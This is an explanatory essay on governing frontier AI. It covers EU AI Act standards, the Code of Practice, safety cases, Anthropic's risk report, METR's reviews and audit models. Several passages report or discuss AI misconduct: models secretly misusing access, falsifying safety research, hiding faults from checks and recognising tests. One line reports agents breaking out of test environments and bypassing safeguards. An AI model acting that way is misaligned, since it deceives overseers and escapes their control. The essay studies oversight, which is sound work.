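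The first standard to appear, EN 18286, covers quality management instead. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October as the date it entered into force. The standard sets out how companies should organise the development, documentation and maintenance of their AI systems. It is useful because the Act requires a quality management system, but an authority couldn't use it to decide whether a hiring tool rejects too many good candidates. The other standards were still in development in October.

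Even the complete set may contain few numerical limits, because the same standards have to cover exam grading, border control and hiring. The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to request further standards, based on the general ones, for AI in products that the EU already regulates. These are meant to spare companies covered by both the AI Act and product law from duplicate tests and paperwork. Numerical limits would also fit better in these standards, since their authors would know what the product is for.

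### The dispute over who writes the standards

In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Bias baked in* that technology companies dominate the standards committees and are in effect writing their own rules. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions. The Commission replied that, according to a survey of the committee, more than half of its experts are independent or come from civil society, public authorities and universities. It added that active industry participation was reasonable because the work requires technical expertise.

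The survey counts people but doesn't measure how much time or influence each one has. Outsiders can't easily check it, and even the Commission can see only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The EU's highest court has ruled that finished harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has a right to see them. But in April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that this ruling didn't settle whether the public may see the committee's minutes or list of participants. In November 2026 the Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

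### Why the high-risk duties were postponed

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for systems in the listed fields and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main reasons it gives are that standards were missing and that national authorities were being appointed slowly. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight member states had given the Commission a point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

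The Commission wanted the duties to start only once standards and other guidance were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final law sets fixed dates instead. Fixed dates prevent an indefinite delay, but the duties could now begin before the standards exist. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that setting a European standard takes six years on average. At that rate, standards the Commission requested in May 2023 would be ready in May 2029.

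The delay also gives companies longer to bring high-risk systems to market before the new duties apply. If a company has sold even one unit of a system before the new date, it can generally keep selling the same model after that date without meeting the duties, provided the design stays the same.

Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time. Someone who wanted stricter rules could make the same complaint, because the amendment changes when companies must show that a risk is acceptable but not how anyone would decide whether it is.

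### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The rules for general-purpose models don't depend on a stated purpose. Under the Act, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications).

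Training a typical language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that makes

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed it, although a third more text is unlikely to turn a harmless model into a dangerous one.

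The threshold is crude but practical. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, and nobody has to design a test or worry that it was done badly. The threshold determines which models get closer examination, but it doesn't limit how dangerous they may be. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk.

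Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, therefore calls for adjusting the threshold over time and adding tests of capability.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Annex 13*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of weights, the training data, the computing power, test results, how autonomously the model can work and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. The number of users is the only one of these criteria that indicates how many people a faulty model could affect.

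### What the Code of Practice requires

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act describes these duties in a few lines. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, explains how a company can fulfil them. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

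For each of these, the company defines risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, although the company may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

The company then adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for changes after release. Suppose a tier starts at solving 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, and the margin is ten percentage points. The company would treat a model that scored 52% as having reached the tier. If users later found better tools that raised the score to 61%, the stronger safeguards would already be in place. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. The Code doesn't prescribe the test, the threshold or the margin.

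Before release, the company sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. This makes it similar to the safety case for a driverless car. For its most capable models, the company normally has to update the report at least every six months. The public may see only a summary.

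Independent evaluators also have to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched openly and found nobody qualified. A company that finds nobody has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter sets a minimum standard far above existing industry practice. But a company can follow a demanding process and still choose a weak limit. METR (2025) published a safety framework template based mainly on the chapter, and warned that it didn't believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

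The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the website GPAI Safeguards. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, but they have to show in another way that they comply.

### What the AI Office can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions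 about their safety duties.

These powers are much stronger than anything a voluntary framework provides, but the office needs staff to use them. Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. The office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies, and CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office expects to use formal powers when discussions are not enough. It also depends on companies for information. 高 reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a member of the European Parliament who had led work on the Act complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

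The office can check whether a signatory followed its own tiers and can challenge the reasoning in a model report, but it has no official figure for how much risk is too much. Following the Code also creates no presumption of conformity, so companies don't get the legal protection of a harmonised standard.

### Why these standards are hard to write

European standards depend on consensus among experts appointed by national bodies. Once the experts agree on a text, anyone can comment on the draft. This works well for kettles, which change little in six years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after its predecessor. At that pace, a developer would release about 29 models in six years.

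Harms to people's rights are a problem even for a product with a fixed use. *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, a presentation by André, a Commission official, describes the law as product safety legislation with an added layer of fundamental rights. Engineers have long experience with product safety but much less with rights.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. A hiring tool that selects exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes, but it selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. To select 40% of each, it would have to reject ten qualified people from group A and accept ten unqualified people from group B. A standard can specify how to calculate either the error rate or the selection rate, but choosing between them is a legal and political decision, especially if group B has fewer qualified applicants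 because of earlier discrimination.

General-purpose models make this even harder, because the company responsible for meeting a requirement often lacks the information to do so. Under the Act, the maker of a hiring tool will be responsible for the quality of the data used to train it. If the tool runs on another company's model, its maker has never seen most of that data. The model's developer has to describe the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, but anyone writing a standard would have to specify what information to pass on without knowing what every later product will need.

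### Whether to wait

The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models because it wants to test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. A good argument for waiting is that standards can become outdated. If the EU had adopted a hacking test in 2023, the best models might now solve every task in it. If the standard required particular safeguards, a company could use outdated ones and still have the presumption of conformity. Authorities would then have to prove that its model was unsafe, so a bad standard could protect the company better than no standard. The Commission can withdraw a standard from the Official Journal, but writing a replacement could take years.

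Waiting also has drawbacks. Until there is a standard, each company chooses its own tiers, margins and tests, and one that sets its tiers very high can follow the Code without adding many safeguards. The practices companies adopt in the meantime will probably shape the eventual standard, because their staff will have most of the experience. Consumer groups and trade unions have seats on the committee for high-risk systems, but general-purpose models have no such committee where these groups could object.

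The argument for waiting is much stronger for particular tests and safeguards than for limits on harm, which don't become outdated whenever a new model appears. Aviation's numerical limit dates from the 1960s and has outlasted several generations of software and methods for checking compliance. The EU could also agree now on what counts as severe harm, which baseline companies should compare their models with, and how they should report uncertainty.

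Standards bodies may not be the right ones to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the Commission's checklist, they should avoid interpreting legal requirements, and the Act doesn't define "acceptable". Legislators or the Commission would have to set the limit, and engineers could then work out how to test for it.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for setting a standard from six years to four and letting companies use interim results to help show that they comply. For AI, the use of interim results could matter more than the shorter timetable, because a committee could publish definitions and reporting rules while its members still disagreed about the tests.

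## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review: auditing without an agreed standard

The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to explain why a model's remaining risk is acceptable, but it sets no limit against which to judge the explanation. This explanation resembles a safety case, and engineers in other industries have decades of experience with good and bad ones. In August 2026 Anthropic published something close to a safety case about the risk of its models acting against its wishes. Two months later METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, reviewed it and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the argument fell far short of establishing it.

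### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case, like those for driverless cars, uses evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes such an argument as defensible, which matters because a regulator or auditor should be able to challenge it and check whether it is sound.

A common way to write one is to separate claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "this kettle's handle will not burn anyone who lifts it". The evidence might be a laboratory's temperature readings. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. In this case, it is that skin doesn't burn at the measured temperature, and that the laboratory heated the kettle at least as much as any user would.

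*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a model lacks a particular harmful ability. The evidence could be that the model failed every practice task, and the argument could be that a model with this ability would have passed at least some of them. If the testers gave the model the wrong tools, the claim could be false even though the evidence was accurate. A reviewer therefore has to examine the arguments as closely as the test results.

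### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the previous month without noticing how badly the crew handed over unfinished work between shifts.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator. Operators of British nuclear sites and large chemical plants already had to produce similar documents, and regulations extended this requirement to offshore platforms in 1992. Platforms differ so much that no rulebook could list every danger on each one. Under Cullen's system, the operator, which knows the platform best, has to find the dangers and convince the regulator that it has controlled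 them. The same reasoning makes safety cases attractive for AI, where detailed rules don't exist and the developer knows far more about its system than anyone else.

Safety cases can also fail badly. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared most of the Nimrod's safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government-commissioned investigation by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had been the best chance to catch the flaw. But the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards on its list unresolved.

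### Where the method strains

Lee and colleagues explain that a traditional safety case relies on a precise specification, hazards that engineers can list in advance, and parts that behave predictably. Once the engineers have validated the system, the case stays largely valid until someone changes the design. British platform operators must thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years.

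A developer discovers many of a model's abilities only after training it, so the list of hazards is never finished. There is often no correct answer to score a model against, so developers argue that the model is no worse than some existing tool, which may itself never have passed a safety test. The company that writes the safety case also may not control the model. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. If such a system ran on another company's model, an update to that model could invalidate the safety case without the government's knowledge.

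Their solution is a set of templates for common kinds of argument, which a developer would update as new test results came in. A template can prevent a developer from leaving out a step, but the developer still has to supply evidence that each step is sound.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an aspiration, and said the company couldn't yet produce them with the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

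### What Anthropic argued

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the company's models might take harmful actions on their own initiative. It found the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose, and published it with an internal review and a review by METR.

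Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much longer and gives the company's view of its models as of 15 July, including one used only internally. One part deals with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic considered the risk that a model with wide access to an organisation's systems would quietly misuse that access, for example by falsifying the results of safety research. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

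The argument consists of eight claims. Five of them assess three kinds of misalignment:

| Misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, present in most situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, present only in certain situations | Low expected harm | Likely |

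Two more claims cover what the table leaves out: that Anthropic has thought of the important ways a catastrophe could happen, and that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

The remaining claim supports much of the rest. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to be good at secretly undermining the checks on them. If this is true, then finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. An invented example shows how much depends on it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a severe hidden fault, and that the company's checks would catch such a fault nine times in ten. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

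(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

But if the model were good enough at hiding that the checks would catch the fault only two times in ten, the same clean result would leave a chance of

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2%

Anthropic lists this weakness first among the limitations of its argument. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. One of its supporting claims is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely, which resembles the reasoning about the Nimrod. Unlike the Nimrod's engineers, Anthropic didn't rely on the past record alone, and it published its doubts. It also included Claude's review of the assessment, which is questionable evidence because Claude might be hiding something.

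### What METR could see and what it concluded

METR published its review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas for the 2025 trial run METR had also received written answers and interviewed staff (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic had the right to veto the 2026 review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions.

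METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, chiefly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and on its training of models to behave well. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

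A conclusion that depends on limited capability doesn't stay valid for long. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, and 3.2 months passed between 15 July and the day the review appeared. At that rate, the horizon of the best models would have grown by a factor of

2^(3.2 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.85

A time horizon doesn't measure how well a model can deceive its developer, so this isn't an estimate of how much the risk grew. But METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, seven weeks before it published its verdict on the older ones.

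Based on METR's review, Anthropic would pass if a regulator required only that independent experts think the risk is probably low, but it would fail if the regulator required evidence strong enough to expose an unacceptable risk. Aviation is closer to the second requirement, because a manufacturer has to demonstrate that its design is safe, and an inspector's belief that it probably is would not be enough. Neither requirement applied to Anthropic, so the review had no automatic consequence.

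### Three reviews and no pass mark

METR has reviewed other parts of Anthropic's reports, including the argument that Anthropic's models would not cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) assessed the February version of that argument in May, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR used | METR's conclusion |
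|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Risk from automated research is very low | The report and some non-public material | The report doesn't adequately support the claim |
| October 2026 | Risk from misalignment is low | The internal report | Probably true, but the report can't confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low | The private report and extensive non-public data | True, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

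These are careful judgements, but METR had to decide for itself what "adequately" and "confidently" should mean. Another competent reviewer could define them differently and reach a different verdict from the same evidence. A laboratory that measures a kettle's handle has to apply the limit set in the standard.

In November METR and Anthropic agreed about the risk but disagreed about whether the models had clearly stayed below Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company had revised since the previous report. When a company writes, revises and interprets its own threshold, an auditor who disagrees has no external standard to cite.

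Comparing companies would be harder still. Lee and colleagues point out that two teams may mean substantially different things by a "robustness claim". They propose that a government body or accredited auditor check each safety case, and that a registry store the approved ones so that officials can compare them. Officials could then at least see differences in wording.

### Four levels of assurance

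*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including its computers, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions. At the highest level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

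The best current practice corresponds to AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a minimum for all frontier AI. They think the leading companies should soon reach AAL-2, which requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's word. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 because some of the necessary methods don't exist, so Brundage and colleagues recommend research and early trials.

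This scale would help readers of METR's work see how much checking supports a conclusion, since a lightweight review of one document and an investigation lasting months might both end with the words "risk is low". But the levels grade the audit, not the model. An auditor at AAL-4 could establish beyond doubt that a company follows its safety policy exactly, even if the policy permits far too much risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare companies with their own policies, the law and the industry's best practice, none of which yet contains an agreed limit on harm.

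They also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, instead of remaining on a website as "stale PDFs". Serious incidents and new releases would trigger another review. If this rule had applied in October, METR's conclusion would have expired once Anthropic's models became capable enough to undermine it.

Several of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. But the proposal also includes tough rules for auditors, such as an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

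### Assessors inside the companies

An auditor can learn much more inside a company than from documents the company sends out. To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit.

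Six weeks later Anthropic changed the arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can no longer veto their reports, though it can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

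OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

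Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, and the regulator can order the bank to raise more. METR has no such minimum and can't give orders, and it has made clear in the past that it didn't claim to be an auditor. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. In November, METR told the public that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, which the company had little reason to publicize. That kind of disclosure puts some pressure on a company, even though it can't force the company to act.

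### Secrecy and access

Giving a reviewer more access doesn't necessarily let the public see more of the evidence. In November METR also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

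Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence is serious. If publishing it helped competitors build more capable models sooner, an audit could increase the danger it was meant to assess. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its reasoning, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still can't check that reasoning. This matters more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

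Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, while the public gets a shorter version. A regulator with the full report could use its legal powers to check the auditor. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. If two teams ran the same test and got the same result, the public would have less need to trust either of them.

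Auditors who hold companies' secrets also become targets. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to run publicly available models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. As auditors learn more about how companies train and protect their models, a theft from an auditor could do as much damage as a theft from a developer.

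### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually pay the accountants who audit them, which gives the accountants a reason not to upset their clients. METR avoided this conflict by evaluating Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It can afford to work unpaid because it raises money elsewhere, including commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026.

An evaluator that works for free doesn't depend on the developer for money, but it still needs the developer's permission to examine a model. If the developer withdraws that permission, the evaluator has little to publish. Donors can also stop funding evaluators, and a few nonprofits could hardly examine every important model this way.

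Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Its other evaluators include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm that also earns money helping businesses adopt Claude. Accenture may do careful work, but it benefits when customers trust Claude.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose such relationships. They also recommend standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and its auditor. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. One possibility is for a public body to choose auditors and pay them from a levy on all large developers.

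### Laws that require audits

So far, companies have mostly let auditors in voluntarily. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Several US states have passed laws, but most require disclosure rather than an audit.

SB 53, the California law that requires published safety frameworks, also requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

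The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. By then, auditors will need staff, secure offices and some agreement on method.

Unless someone sets a limit on risk before 2028, auditors will mainly be able to check whether a company has kept its own promises. These checks are useful, because a company that ignores its safety policy is dangerous even if the policy is good, but they give companies a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic had written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin said the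 second framework contained no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is accurate, an auditor using only that framework could find Anthropic fully compliant without assessing the internal model covered by Anthropic's risk report.

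## Proposals for common safety levels based on capability

An auditor who checks an AI company against the company's own safety policy can't fail it for having a weak policy. In November 2026, a US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, called for the government to publish a common scale. Each model would get a hazard level, and each level would require certain safeguards. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, recounts that AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards the same year.

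NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels and a plan for putting them into practice. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and buildings, and test whether the safeguards matched each model's level. The examiners would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions.

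The agencies would also test the levels against real incidents. For each one, they could check what level the model would have been assigned beforehand and whether that level's safeguards would have prevented the incident. This would expose levels that are too lenient about cyberattacks, but the agencies couldn't test the biological levels this way because there has been no AI-assisted pandemic.

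### How nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels work

One of the proposal's two models is the Department of Energy's system for classifying its nuclear facilities by how far the effects of an accident could reach. An accident at a category 1 facility could seriously affect people outside the site. At a category 2 facility, it could affect people elsewhere on the site, and at a category 3 facility, only those close by.

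Engineers assign categories 2 and 3 mainly by the weight of the radioactive material in a facility. Under the 1992 version of the department's standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a facility in category 3, and 900 grams put it in category 2. The department set the larger threshold at the amount that, if an accident released material, could give someone 100 metres away a dose of about 1 rem, roughly that of a CT scan of the abdomen.

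Because every threshold refers to a dose, engineers can add different materials together. Suppose a laboratory has 450 grams of plutonium-239, and 60% of the category 2 amount of another material. The total is

450 ÷ 900 + 0.6 = 1.1

A result above 1 puts the laboratory in category 2, although neither material would do so alone. Engineers assign the category as though safeguards such as ventilation had failed. The operator must then show in a separate safety analysis that its safeguards are good enough, and the department must approve the analysis.

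The other model is the system of biosafety levels in a manual from two US health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health. Biologists first put a microbe into one of four risk groups, depending on how serious a disease it causes and whether a treatment exists. They then choose one of four biosafety levels based on the risk group and what they plan to do with the microbe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, laboratories could test patients' samples at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus.

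| Biosafety level | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1 | Handwashing, no food in the laboratory |
| 2 | Restricted access, ventilated cabinets for work that could create droplets |
| 3 | Two sets of doors, air that flows only inwards |
| 4 | Suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets |

A high safety level still allows work to continue. Laboratories study Ebola at biosafety level 4, for example. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels and, in a passage that METR quotes, said it wanted to make the use of more capable models safe rather than prohibit their development.

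People trust these safeguards because engineers can measure how well they work. A high-efficiency air filter has to catch at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, which are among the hardest to stop, and a technician can test it where it is installed. Biologists also learned from infection records. By 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike had collected 3,921 cases of laboratory infection, fewer than a fifth of which followed a known accident. This suggested that people were inhaling droplets they couldn't see, which is why the ventilated cabinets are important.

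Even so, the right level doesn't guarantee safety. In 2004, researchers in Beijing apparently removed the SARS virus from a high-containment laboratory after a treatment that was meant to kill it but didn't. Nine people fell ill and one died.

An AI scale would have no equivalent of the dose. A model may solve 80% of a set of hacking exercises, but nobody can convert that score into harm at a given distance. The safeguards would also be harder to trust. An attacker can reword a request that an AI filter has blocked, whereas a virus doesn't change when a filter stops it. The AI filter may therefore stop a smaller share of attacks this month than it did in last month's test.

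Six months is long enough to publish descriptions of the levels, but probably not to find out which safeguards work. The CDC introduced the idea of rising levels of containment in 1974, but the first edition of the full manual didn't appear until 1984. Early levels could still be useful. If they required every company to use the same definition of a novice and the same baseline, outsiders could at least compare test results.

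### The argument for levels based on capability

The case for such a scale has four premises:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance.
2. Some severe harms become much more likely once the wrong person has access to an ability, whatever product provides it.
3. The developer can add safeguards against these harms more cheaply than anyone else.
4. Testers can find out what a model can do before its release.

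If all four are true, developers should have to assign each model a safety level based on its abilities before releasing it, and apply the safeguards for that level.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early and detailed version of this case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They described three problems for regulators: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, released models are hard to make reliably safe, and the abilities can spread quickly when someone steals, copies or publishes a model. They recommended that regulators develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and have powers to enforce the standards, possibly including licences.

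In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed rules that take effect automatically when models reach certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Legislators would not have to predict how fast AI will improve or pass a new law for each generation of models. Developers would bear the burden of showing that their plans keep risks acceptable.

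The premise about cost draws on accident law, where the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 5,000 companies build products on one model, and each would have to spend $20,000 on a filter for questions about biological weapons. Together they would spend $100 million, while the model's developer might build one filter for $5 million. The developer's filter would also protect better, because someone seeking help with a weapon needs only one product without a filter.

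The argument is strongest for biological weapons, which fit every premise fairly well. It is weaker for other harms, and the companies that use capability thresholds don't apply them to every harm. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, explains why developers' frameworks include only large-scale risks to public safety and national security.

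Testing before release may also be too late. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in October that risks now emerge while developers are still building a model (AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)). A developer would therefore have to assign a provisional level during training and raise it whenever tests found new abilities.

### The argument for standards based on use

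The opposing case also has a clear structure:

1. Whether an ability causes harm depends on who uses it, for what, and what defences they meet.
2. Regulators in each field understand these circumstances and already have authority over many of the organisations involved.
3. Many of the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and plain mistakes, don't grow with a model's ability.

On this view, safety requirements should apply to products and the organisations that use them.

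Narayanan and Kapoor defended the first premise in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or file. The text can be identical to that of an honest email, such as one asking a colleague to look at an invoice. The danger is in the link, which the model may never receive. A developer could stop its model from helping phishers only by making it refuse ordinary office work. An email provider can check the link and the sender, so Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model.

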